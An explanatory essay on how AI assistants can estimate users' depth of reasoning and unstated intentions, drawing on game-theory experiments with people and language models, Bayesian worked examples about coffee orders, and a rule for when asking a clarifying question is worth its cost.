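An assistant that assumes only 0.5% of experienced users would ask her first question as a test estimates a 94% chance that she is a beginner. She then asks about early repayment charges, a question that experienced users are ten times as likely to ask. The first assistant's estimate falls to 15%, but the second's is still 63%, so it keeps explaining basics she doesn't need. She may well decide that it failed her test, even though its arithmetic was correct.

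A user who doubts the assistant may also ask for less than she wants. Suppose she would like every table in a report reformatted but asks the assistant to fix only one, because she expects it to make a mess of the job. If it fixes that table and never offers to do the rest, she won't find out that it could have done them all, and she will go on doubting it. If the assistant learns from such requests, it will also mistake them for evidence that people want only small pieces of help.

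The assistant can fix the table and add a sentence offering to do the others. Reformatting them all without asking would be a poor solution, since plenty of people who ask for one table want only one. The offer takes the user a second or two to read, and it corrects her idea of what the assistant can do, which guessing her wishes correctly would not do by itself.

This last kind of misreading may become more common as assistants improve. A user who learned to break everything into small steps for an older model has no particular reason to stop, and a newer model that takes her small requests at face value will work like the old one.

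### Coding agents and unstated wishes

Researchers have mostly studied missed intentions by giving assistants instructions that leave something out. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) notes that traditional automated agents without enough context tend to take such instructions literally and fail. Language models may do better, since some studies suggest that they can track what other people believe. But the paper points out that tests of this ability usually consist of questions about people's beliefs. They don't show whether a model can use its answers to act on an unclear instruction.

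Misunderstandings of what a user wants are easy to spot in programming, because the user can check whether the program does it. *ToM-SWE* (2025) reports that coding agents still struggle to infer users' intentions, especially when an instruction is vague or depends on earlier conversations. It proposes dividing the work between two agents. One writes the code, while the other uses past and present conversations to model the user's goals, constraints and preferences, remembers what it learns, and advises the first.

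The researchers tested the pair on programming tasks that came with a simulated user and a history of earlier conversations. The pair completed 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for OpenHands, a leading coding agent at the time. Professional developers then used the system in their daily work for three weeks and found it useful 86% of the time.

Such a large improvement suggests that many of the failures came from misunderstanding the user rather than from weak programming. Coding agents have become much better since 2025, so the 18.1% is a poor guide to how current ones would do. But better programming skills don't help an agent know what a particular developer prefers if she mentioned it only in a conversation last month.

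The simulated users are a reason for caution, since real people may leave out different things for different reasons. The developers' ratings are reassuring here, but a rating of "useful" doesn't show how much the second agent contributed.

The result is also weaker evidence about depth than it may seem. The second agent combines memory with inference, and much of what it needs to know may be simple. Suppose a developer asks for a new feature and doesn't mention tests. She may expect the agent to write them anyway, or she may not want any. The agent could reason about what she thinks it will assume, or it could check whether she kept or deleted the tests last time.

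## What depth current language models attribute to people

An assistant built on a language model picks up assumptions about people in training. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, so researchers try to infer them by giving models the games and choices that economists and psychologists give to people. The results look contradictory unless we separate three things that these tests can measure.

A model's guess in the two-thirds guessing game can reflect its own depth of reasoning, the depth it attributes to other people, or an attempt to imitate one of them. A model that guesses 15 may have reasoned three steps down from 50. It may instead have reasoned to 0 but expected the other players to average 22.5, which makes 15 the best reply. Or it may have been playing a student who would say 15.

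An assistant mainly needs to judge correctly how deeply a person reasons. A model that can reason through ten steps doesn't help Ben if it treats him as able to do the same. Imitating people's reasoning matters more to developers who test assistants on simulated users, because those users should vary as much as real ones do. To check this, researchers compare the full spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

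Most of these experiments are games between strangers. They don't measure how deeply a model thinks its user is reasoning about the model, so they are only indirectly relevant to Ana's coffee order.

### Expecting people to be rational

A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value would choose it over a certain $4, but many people would take the $4. Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people.

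When the models reasoned step by step, most of them predicted choices much more rational than the ones people had made:

| | Correlation with the choice of higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

Skipping the reasoning didn't make the models' predictions more realistic. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value dropped to 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices also dropped, to 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo's answers without reasoning were best described as a mixture of predicting rational choices and ignoring the probabilities. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's real choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

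The models also inferred preferences from choices, using the 47 choices of sweets or electric shocks that Jern and colleagues had given to people. GPT-4o ranked the choices by how strongly each showed a preference, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. GPT-4o seems to share people's habit of interpreting each other as more rational than they are.

This is a problem for an assistant because its mistakes will look like good judgment. Suppose 30% of users strongly dislike risk, and 95% of those would choose a savings account with a guaranteed return over one that pays more on average. When a user chooses the guaranteed account, an assistant that expects only 5% of the remaining 70% to choose it will put the chance that she strongly dislikes risk at 89%. If 40% of that group would actually choose it, out of habit or haste, the correct figure is 50%.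 A friend watching her choose might well agree with the assistant, and so might the people who rate its answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings may teach a model what people expect, while training on text people wrote may teach it how they behave. They didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, but they cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves.

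The five models date from 2024, but newer ones show signs of a similar tendency towards expected value. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play games for which there were records of human play. In one game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, knowing that one contains a bomb. Each box earns a point, but the bomb wipes out all the points, so opening 50 boxes earns the most on average.

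Huang and colleagues compared models' answers with people's using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the bomb game, the distance was 17.7 for 11 of the 14 general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This agreement suggests that they all gave the same answer nearly every time, presumably 50. But the prompt told them only that they were playing a game, so their answers show how they play and not necessarily what they expect of people.

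Neither result is about depth of reasoning, because someone choosing between gambles has no other player to think about. The mistake is closer to setting β too high in the noisy-rational model. A language model could predict that people do perfect arithmetic and still predict that they take only one step when reasoning about each other.

### What a low guess implies

The guessing game provides more direct evidence on depth. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play 16 versions that other researchers had already run with people. Each prompt described the opponents, who ranged from first-year students to the audience of a game theory conference. The published study covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models overestimated how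 logical both students and experienced scientists would be, and often lost by playing "too smart".

An earlier version of the study tested five models from 2024 on each prompt 50 times. Four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) guessed lower than people in all six versions of the game for which the study lists a human average. The fifth, a small Llama 3.1 model, mostly guessed higher than people, and its guesses hardly changed with the description of its opponents.

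The target is a fraction of the average guess, so a model can be right to guess lower than the average person. A better test is to divide the model's guess by the fraction, which gives the average that would make the guess right, and compare that with the real average. Against Nagel's students, GPT-4o guessed 21.2 on average when the fraction was two thirds. That would be right if the students averaged 31.7, but they averaged 36.7. The table shows the same calculation for the four versions with 18 players.

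| Opponents and fraction | People's real average | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, half | 27.1 | 33.9 | 29.4 | 20.6 | 26.8 |
| Nagel's students, two thirds | 36.7 | 31.7 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 14.7 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 20.3 |
| Game theory audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 4.1 |

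All four models greatly overestimated how deeply the game theorists would reason. Their errors about students went in both directions. Three of the four predicted higher guesses than first-year economics students made, which means they underestimated the students' reasoning. These figures therefore don't support the claim that models overestimate everyone, but they do suggest that models take a label like "game theory conference" too literally.

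The calculation assumes that each model gave its best reply to what it expected, but the prompt makes that doubtful. It described the model as belonging to the same group as its opponents and having "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." A model could take this as an instruction to act like one of them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered as if it were one of its opponents. When they had low scores on a test of whether people question their first intuition, it wrote that, as someone with a low score, "I tend to go with my first instinct", and chose 35. Its guesses averaged 41.9 against this group and 6.7 against high scorers. For 41.9 to be the best reply, the others would have to average about 63, which hardly anyone would expect. Its guesses against low scorers are therefore better evidence of how it imagines such people than of how it would play against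 them.

The models were partly wrong about how emotions affect people's reasoning. In the original experiment on emotions, anger made people reason less deeply, but sadness made little difference. The models rightly guessed higher when their opponents were angry, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also guessed higher when their opponents were sad.

In the versions with only two players, a guess of 0 can't lose, whatever the other player does. Yet even the four stronger models averaged between 21 and 26 against students and between 10 and 15 against the audience of an academic conference. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models can't apply the idea of an action that is always best. That may be right, but the guesses may not reflect the models' own reasoning. A model faithfully playing a first-year student would also avoid 0, since only 10% of the students in the original experiment chose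 it.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the 11–20 game, gives a different picture. Alekseenko and colleagues report that the models in that study were less sophisticated than people, and Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) note that most of them also failed to reproduce the human spread of reasoning depths under many different conditions.

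The same model can look deeper than people in one game and shallower in another, just as the students Georganas and colleagues tested changed levels between games. The guessing game is also famous, so models have probably read a lot about it and may have much less to go on in other games. In another of its answers, Claude listed the guesses for levels 0 to 3, recalled that studies find people stopping at the second or third, and chose 14 to land just below the level 3 guess.

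### Up against real guesses

Huang and colleagues tested newer models against real people's guesses, without instructing the models to resemble anyone. They used records from MobLab, an online platform for economic games, of a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. They showed each model the results of the earlier rounds and asked it to come as close as possible to the next target.

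The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. These rates are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't report how many people were in each group. Winning 17% of the time would be average in a group of six, where equally good players would each win about 17%, but excellent in a group of 20, where they would each win 5%.

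The comparison between models doesn't depend on group size, and it shows no benefit from more reasoning. GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, a newer reasoning model that won 8% of the time.

Huang and colleagues don't say whether the losing guesses were too high or too low, but another of their tests strongly suggests an answer. In that test, each model made a first-round guess, with no history to go on. If a model always guessed 0, the distance between its guesses and people's would equal people's average guess, which is usually in the thirties. The distance was 35.5 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 34.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 20 for the three Claude models. The three GPT models probably guessed 0 nearly every time, like the game theorist in the earlier example, who did worse than almost all of the ten other players.

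If these models kept the same habit in later rounds, that would explain why they won less often than GPT-4.1. Their guesses would hurt them less in those rounds, though, because people's numbers also fall with practice.

A guess of 0 doesn't prove that a model predicts people will guess 0. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol a person's choices in other games before asking for a first-round guess, the distance fell from 34.7 to 16.9. Those choices didn't explain the guessing game any further, but they may have prompted the model to answer as someone who wouldn't reason all the way to the equilibrium.

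### People against models at Colonel Blotto

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev and colleagues found that people still beat models in tournaments of Colonel Blotto. In their version, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who visits a state more often wins it, and the candidate who wins more states wins the match. In the last of three tournaments, 207 plans from people and 207 from 26 models all played each other, and the top ten plans all came from people.

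The simplest plan is to visit each of the nine states about 11 times. A candidate can beat it by giving up one state and spending those trips on the other eight. Another candidate can beat that plan by giving up two, and so on, so the number of abandoned states roughly measures depth. About 48% of people's plans gave up four states and concentrated on the other five, compared with 19% of the models' plans. The models' plans were close to an even split 27% of the time, compared with 7% for people's.

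Deeper reasoning helped only when it reached the right level. In the last tournament, people whose plans were at level 4 won about 44 more matches than people at level 0. People at levels 1 to 3 did not do clearly better than those at level 0, and neither did people who gave up more than four states.

The average for models hides large differences, because some of the 26 were very small. Each plan played 413 matches, and the published scores imply that people averaged about 238 points and models about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and o3 averaged 268, while two small Llama models averaged about 70. The best models of 2025 were well ahead of the average person, but none of their plans came near the winning score of 357.

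These results describe the models' own play. According to the prompt, roughly half of their opponents would be people and half other models, so a poor plan might come from weak reasoning or from a wrong idea of either group.

### Better memory at the same depth

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a model can do better than people without reasoning more deeply than they do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs. Some programs followed a simple rule, such as playing whatever beat the player's last move. Others tracked the player's habits and tried to beat the player's next move.

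Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the programs with fixed habits more often than people did, mainly because the models detected the patterns sooner. By the end, people who had time to learn were winning at a similar rate. The open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it lost track of the growing record of moves.

Wang and colleagues studied the players' strategies with AlphaEvolve, a system that writes short programs and keeps the ones that best predict each player's next move. In every case, the simplest program that predicted well was a level-1 player, meaning that it looked for patterns in the opponent's moves but didn't account for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same. This fits with how both people and models mostly did worse against programs that adapted to them, since beating those programs requires accounting for their predictions.

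The programs differed in how much they remembered. The one for people simply counted how often the opponent played each move. The ones for the two Gemini models recorded which move tended to follow which, in a table of nine entries, and GPT-5.1's used 27. Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. A count shows a third of each and predicts nothing, while a table of which move follows which predicts everything. (The program for people had another way to learn, because it remembered which replies had paid off in which situations.)

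Wang and colleagues call these programs hypotheses. A program can predict moves well without working the way the player does, and the program for people describes an average that may not fit any one person. A high win rate also does not necessarily indicate deep reasoning. An assistant needs only memory to notice that Ana always leaves out "decaf", and a model could be excellent at this without considering why she does it.

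These findings also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues point out that in a similar study with ten-round games, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

### Describing a crowd and acting like one

When a model answers the same question many times, its answers vary less than those of different people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the guessing game on Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, the guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning.

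People usually get more variety from a model by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. In Teo's tests, this mostly spread the guesses more widely around the same number and didn't create new groups at other levels. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from 100, a starting point that Nagel found implausible for people.

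Larger models generally guessed lower, but with exceptions that should make us wary of assigning levels to models. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 in its most compressed form, which would suggest extremely deep reasoning, but 44.5 in a less compressed form. These are small models from an older family, and Teo's paper is a working draft, so its explanation that a model recalls a fixed level for each type of game needs testing on stronger models.

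Huang and colleagues found too little variety in the answers of much stronger models. They measured the standard deviation of answers in nine tasks involving games, surveys and personality tests. The general-purpose models for which they report this figure showed between 53% and 70% of the human standard deviation. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, showed 93%.

They also asked each model to describe how people's answers would be distributed, instead of collecting its own answers one at a time. Both distances in the table are averages over nine roles in economic games. A smaller distance means a closer match to people's answers.

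| Model | Spread compared with people's | Distance when playing | Distance when describing people | Guessing games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 24.9 | 6.5 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 16% |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 16.9 | 32.3 | 4% |

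The general-purpose models described people about three to four times more accurately than they acted like them. Centaur acted like people more accurately than it described them, and it was also poor at winning. Describing people, acting like them and winning seem to be largely separate abilities, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

This is fairly good news for assistants, whose job is closer to predicting what people will do than to acting like them. A model that plays 0 itself may still have a reasonable idea of how people play when asked. But many of these games are about generosity or trust, so the distances don't show how accurately a model judges how deeply people reason. An assistant also has to use what it knows when it reads a message, without a researcher first prompting it to think about the population.

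### Adding the missing levels

Developers can also supply the variety in reasoning depth themselves. Manning and Horton gave copies of GPT-4o instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning, and looked for the mixture that best matched players' requests in Arad and Rubinstein's original 11–20 game. They then checked the mixture on other versions of the game before using it to make new predictions.

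The danger is that almost any set of instructions can match one set of results. Suppose people who have $20 to share offer a stranger between $6 and $9. A model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both cases. In Manning and Horton's own tests, copies of GPT-4o posing as historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one version of the 11–20 game but did poorly in others.

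The mixture of depths did better. In four new games with numbers from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10, its predictions of people's choices had 53% to 73% less error than those of GPT-4o without instructions. In the 1,500 random games, it gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and it also beat the cognitive hierarchy model. GPT-4o could evidently act at several depths, but it produced the human mixture only when instructed to.

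A mixture like this predicts how a group behaves, but an assistant has to predict one person, and training on human behaviour seems to help much less with that. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 649,000 records of people's choices, survey answers and related research. The models' match to whole groups improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions for individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

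Predictions about individuals also depend heavily on what the model is given about their past behavior. When Claude Opus 5 was given someone's earlier guesses in the same guessing game, its prediction of their next guess was off by about 11 on average. When it was given only their behavior in other games, its prediction of their first guess was off by about 20. Part of this gap arises because people's numbers move closer together as the game goes on, which makes later guesses easier to predict. But the larger error is also what we would expect if a person's depth of reasoning in one game reveals little about their depth in another.

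## Estimating depth during the interaction

An assistant can estimate depth during the conversation instead of fixing it beforehand. It can give each level a probability, revise the probabilities after every message, and let every level that is still plausible influence what it does. Wagner and colleagues favour this approach because people vary in depth and there may be no single correct level.

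### Two orders of coffee

Suppose all the assistant knows about a customer is that her last order was decaf. It can start from the shares that Franke and Degen estimated for speakers in their picture game. The other figures in this table are invented for the example.

| Customer | Starting share | Writes just "coffee" when she wants decaf again | Writes just "coffee" when she wants ordinary coffee |
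|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: writes anything true | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Level 1: writes for a literal reader | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Level 2: expects the assistant to fill gaps from her last order | 4% | 90% | 5% |

She writes "two bags of coffee", the assistant asks which kind, and she answers "decaf". By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities of levels 0, 1 and 2 are proportional to 0.12 × 0.50, 0.84 × 0.05 and 0.04 × 0.90. The same exchange happens the next week, and the assistant updates again from these probabilities.

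| | Start | After one order | After two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 12% | 43% | 47% |
| Level 1 | 84% | 30% | 3% |
| Level 2 | 4% | 26% | 50% |

The assistant can now be fairly sure that she doesn't write for a literal reader. But it can't tell whether she is like Ana (level 2) or Ben (level 0), because both often leave the word out when they want decaf.

The assistant learns most about how she reasons when she wants something different, because her wording then helps distinguish the levels. If she next wants ordinary coffee but still writes only "coffee", the probability of level 0 rises to 90%. If she writes "ordinary coffee" instead, the probability of level 2 rises to 64%.

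Now suppose her third message is just "coffee", and that before reading it the assistant thought she was equally likely to want either kind. It averages over the levels to find how probable the message is in each case:

- If she wants decaf: 0.465 × 0.50 + 0.033 × 0.05 + 0.502 × 0.90 = 0.686
- If she wants ordinary coffee: 0.465 × 0.50 + 0.033 × 0.05 + 0.502 × 0.05 = 0.259

The probability that she wants decaf is 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.259), or 73%. The same calculation for her first message would have given 57%. An assistant that used only the most likely level would now be 95% sure of decaf, even though level 2 is less than four percentage points ahead of level 0.

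(A real assistant would also notice that she keeps buying decaf and stop treating the two kinds as equally likely. For a regular order, that may matter more than anything it learns about her depth.)

People's levels change from task to task, so when the user moves on from coffee to her mortgage, the assistant should reset its estimate to roughly the starting shares.

### Three opponents at rock-paper-scissors

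*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people and language models make this kind of adjustment. It analysed the moves of 184 people who each played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three opponents. The players believed they were facing humans, but their opponents were programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. The level-0 program based its moves on its own past moves, the level-1 program based its moves on predictions of the player's, and the level-2 program allowed for a player who was trying to predict its moves.

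The researchers couldn't see what players thought of their opponents, so they inferred it by fitting a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment) to the moves. A player in this model works much like the coffee assistant. She starts by treating every level she can imagine as equally likely. In each round she works out what an opponent at each level would play, averages those predictions using her current probabilities, and picks a good reply. After seeing the real move, she shifts her probabilities towards the levels that predicted it. She can imagine only opponents below her own maximum level, so she must be able to reason at level 3 to recognise a level-2 opponent.

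The best reply to an opponent is to play one level higher. The table shows whether each group did so, and how its average score per round changed each time the opponent's level rose by one. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one.

| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Change in score per extra level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Adapted | Partly adapted | Did not adapt | −0.03 |
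| DeepSeek | Adapted | Partly adapted | Did not adapt | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | +0.06 |

GPT-5 also had the highest score against all three opponent programs, but some people could recognise deep opponents too. CHASE estimated that 80 people, 43% of the players, could reason up to three steps. By the end of each set of rounds, their beliefs about the opponent's level were better than chance for all three programs. Most one-off experiments find far fewer people at level 3, but CHASE estimates the furthest a person can go, not how far they go in every round.

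The comparison favoured the models in some ways. People had three seconds to move and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and saw the last ten rounds written out. When judging who adapted, the researchers also left out the 45% of rounds in which no level had a probability above one half.

Players who adapted correctly more often scored hardly any better, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Perhaps players can read an opponent well and still gain little, or perhaps the estimates of what players believed are too rough to show the benefit.

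Sohail and colleagues also tested whether it helps to make a model predict its opponent's choice before making its own. They used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. DeepSeek's average earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 cents a round, close to the equivalent of 27 for people, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Without the instruction to predict, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, so some of its improvement may have come just from shirking less often. Writing down a theory about its user may likewise help an assistant even if the theory is wrong.

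### When both cars swerve

Two cars meet on a narrow road, and both drivers swerve to the same side. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why agents that want the same outcome can fail when their levels of theory of mind don't fit together.

In the simplest test, two language-model agents repeatedly choose A or B, and both earn five points when they choose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A. A level-0 agent treats its partner's choice as fixed, so it switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

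Two level-0 agents therefore keep switching together, and two level-1 agents each wait for the other to move. Only pairs one level apart break the deadlock. Over 15 rounds, they earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned nothing.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It simulates a partner at each of levels 0, 1 and 2 and counts how often each simulation mispredicts the real partner's action. One version always uses the simulation with the fewest mistakes. The other multiplies a simulation's weight by e^(−1), or about 0.37, after every mistake and picks a simulation at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

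If only the level-0 simulation is wrong in the first round, its weight becomes 16% and the other two become 42% each. When there are two possible actions, this update is the same as Bayes' rule with the assumption that a simulation at the partner's true level is right 73% of the time.

The table compares these agents in the choosing game, in two games about crossing a grid without blocking each other, and in a version of Overcooked. In the last three, fewer steps are better.

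| Pair | Choosing game (points out of 75) | Wide grid (steps, limit 30) | Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | Kitchen (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels that don't fit | 0 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Fixed levels one apart | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Adaptive agent (fewest mistakes) with a fixed partner | 70–75 | 6–8 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Two adaptive agents (fewest mistakes) | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
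| Two adaptive agents (random choice by weight) | 68 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

When a partner reasons at a fixed level, adapting to that partner works almost as well as knowing the level from the start. But two copies of the first version failed when paired in the choosing game, probably because they revised their estimates at the same time and so kept swerving to the same side. Adding some randomness solved the problem.

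An assistant and its user can misjudge each other in a similar way, because people adapt too. Suppose the assistant misses one of Ana's hints. She starts spelling everything out just as the assistant starts looking for hints in her messages.

How much adapting helps also depends on what it is compared with. When different kinds of agent played together in the kitchen, the two adaptive versions took 48 and 49 steps on average, and the fixed-level agents took 56 to 65. But a program trained with a population of partners, without modelling anyone's level, took 49. So adapting avoids the harm of assuming the wrong level, but it may not beat good training that ignores levels.

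Levels also matter less when several responses would work. In a version of the choosing game with three options, two replies worked for every choice, and pairs whose levels didn't fit scored between 35 and 66 points. But Mu and colleagues also made the agents more random in this version, which would have helped break deadlocks too.

All the partners in these experiments were computer agents, and most of them stayed at one level throughout, which people often don't.

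Mu and colleagues stop at level 2 because people rarely seem to go further. An earlier simulation study by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, suggests that going further would add little. In competitive games, their agents gained a lot from the first and second steps of reasoning about an opponent, but much less from a third. The cognitive hierarchy's guesses in the guessing game level off similarly. Each step changes the guess by less than half as much as the one before, because it adds a smaller group of people to the calculation.

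### How far ahead someone looks

An assistant can estimate planning depth in the same way. Jacob and colleagues treat the number of steps a person looks ahead as another unknown, which they call a latent inference budget, and estimate it together with the person's goal. If b is that number,

P(action | goal) = sum over every b of [P(b) × P(action | goal, b)]

The assistant needs a separate prediction for every possible b, but it can make them all in a single search. A search that looks ten steps ahead passes through depths one to nine on the way, so the assistant can record a prediction at each depth.

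The programmer with the unused setting would add it 27% of the time if she looked one edit ahead and 98% of the time if she looked two ahead. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees her add such a setting once, the probability that she looks two edits ahead rises to 78%. After she does it again, the probability is 93%, and the assistant should stop deleting her unused settings.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the noise parameter in the usual model was much the same for all five walkers. The method estimated less accurately how much the walkers valued each exit, even though the simulation followed its assumptions. Jacob and colleagues suggest that these weaker estimates caused the method's remaining errors in predicting the walkers' moves.

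They also applied the method to chess games between people. The estimated amount of search increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as we would expect. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% for a model that assumed everyone searched the same amount. The difference is small, so the estimates may be more useful for understanding players than for predicting their next moves.

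Knowing someone's planning depth can also change how the assistant should help. If a walker heads for a nearby exit only because she can't see a better one, the assistant should give her a hint at the start rather than clear the way to the one she has chosen.

### What behaviour can't settle

Researchers could estimate how deeply people reasoned in chess and in the rock-paper-scissors experiment because they already knew the players' goals. Chess players want to win, and people in the experiment earned points for winning. An assistant has to infer both a person's goal and how deeply they are reasoning from the same messages.

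Even when a person's goal is known, their actions show their level of reasoning only if different levels lead to different actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* states this condition formally and designs games that meet it up to a chosen level. In one, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. Levels 0 to 9 each pick a different number, but level 10 picks 20, the same as level 0. In Mu and colleagues' choosing game, this kind of overlap already occurs at level 2.

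Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that an observer will find the right level. Four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, saw 30 of an opponent's past choices and had to play one level higher. When the opponent was fairly consistent, they succeeded 80% to 91% of the time in a variant of the 11–20 game and 55% to 66% of the time in the ring game. They succeeded only 10% to 18% of the time in an auction where losers also pay their bids, and less than 3% of the time in a bargaining game.

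Against level-0 opponents, the models tended to describe the opponent correctly but still reason several steps too far. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ben if it recognised that he writes without thinking about it but still read a message into the word he left out.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a deeper problem. Suppose Ben always orders decaf, and the assistant knows what he would order in every possible situation. He may like decaf and order what he likes, prefer ordinary coffee but always order the opposite of what he wants, or have no preference and type the same words every time. All three explanations predict every order perfectly, so the assistant can't tell which is true by observing more orders.

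We can imagine a person who would behave exactly as Ben does no matter what goal he had. Ben's behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal unless the assistant assumes something about how Ben turns goals into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an assistant can't rule out the second and third explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that produces "he likes decaf and orders what he likes" needs very little extra code to produce the opposite, because it only has to reverse both parts. And "he just does this" can be shorter than the truth about a real person, which has to include both what he wants and all the ways he fails to get it. The result depends on the programming language, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable one.

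An assistant therefore needs some assumptions that it can't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

When someone orders coffee, it may be enough to assume that people rarely order the opposite of what they want. It's much harder to interpret someone who says she wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every morning, because sensible people disagree about whether her words or her purchases reflect what she really wants.

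A few such assumptions make other data useful. If the assistant assumes that people return coffee they didn't want, it can use the returns to infer what customers meant by their messages and learn how each customer words a request. A model that predicts people's messages more accurately can still be worse at inferring what they want.

### The price of a question

An assistant can also ask, if it assumes that people usually answer simple questions honestly. The assistant is 73% sure that the customer whose third message was just "coffee" wants decaf. Suppose the wrong bags would cost her £8, counting the trouble, and answering a question would take time and patience worth 50p to her.

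If the assistant guesses decaf, the expected loss is 27% of £8, or about £2.19, so it should ask. In general, asking is better when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Here the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 6%. If it were certain that she was at level 2, the chance would be 5.3% and the expected loss 42p, so it should go ahead without asking. An estimate of her depth is therefore useful even before it is certain, because the assistant can use it to decide when to stop asking her questions.

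The answer also helps with later orders. If she says "ordinary", the assistant learns that she leaves the word out even when she wants a change, and the probability of level 0 rises to 90%. If she says "decaf", the probability of level 2 rises to 66%. The 50p doesn't include this benefit, so an assistant should ask slightly more often early on than the formula implies.

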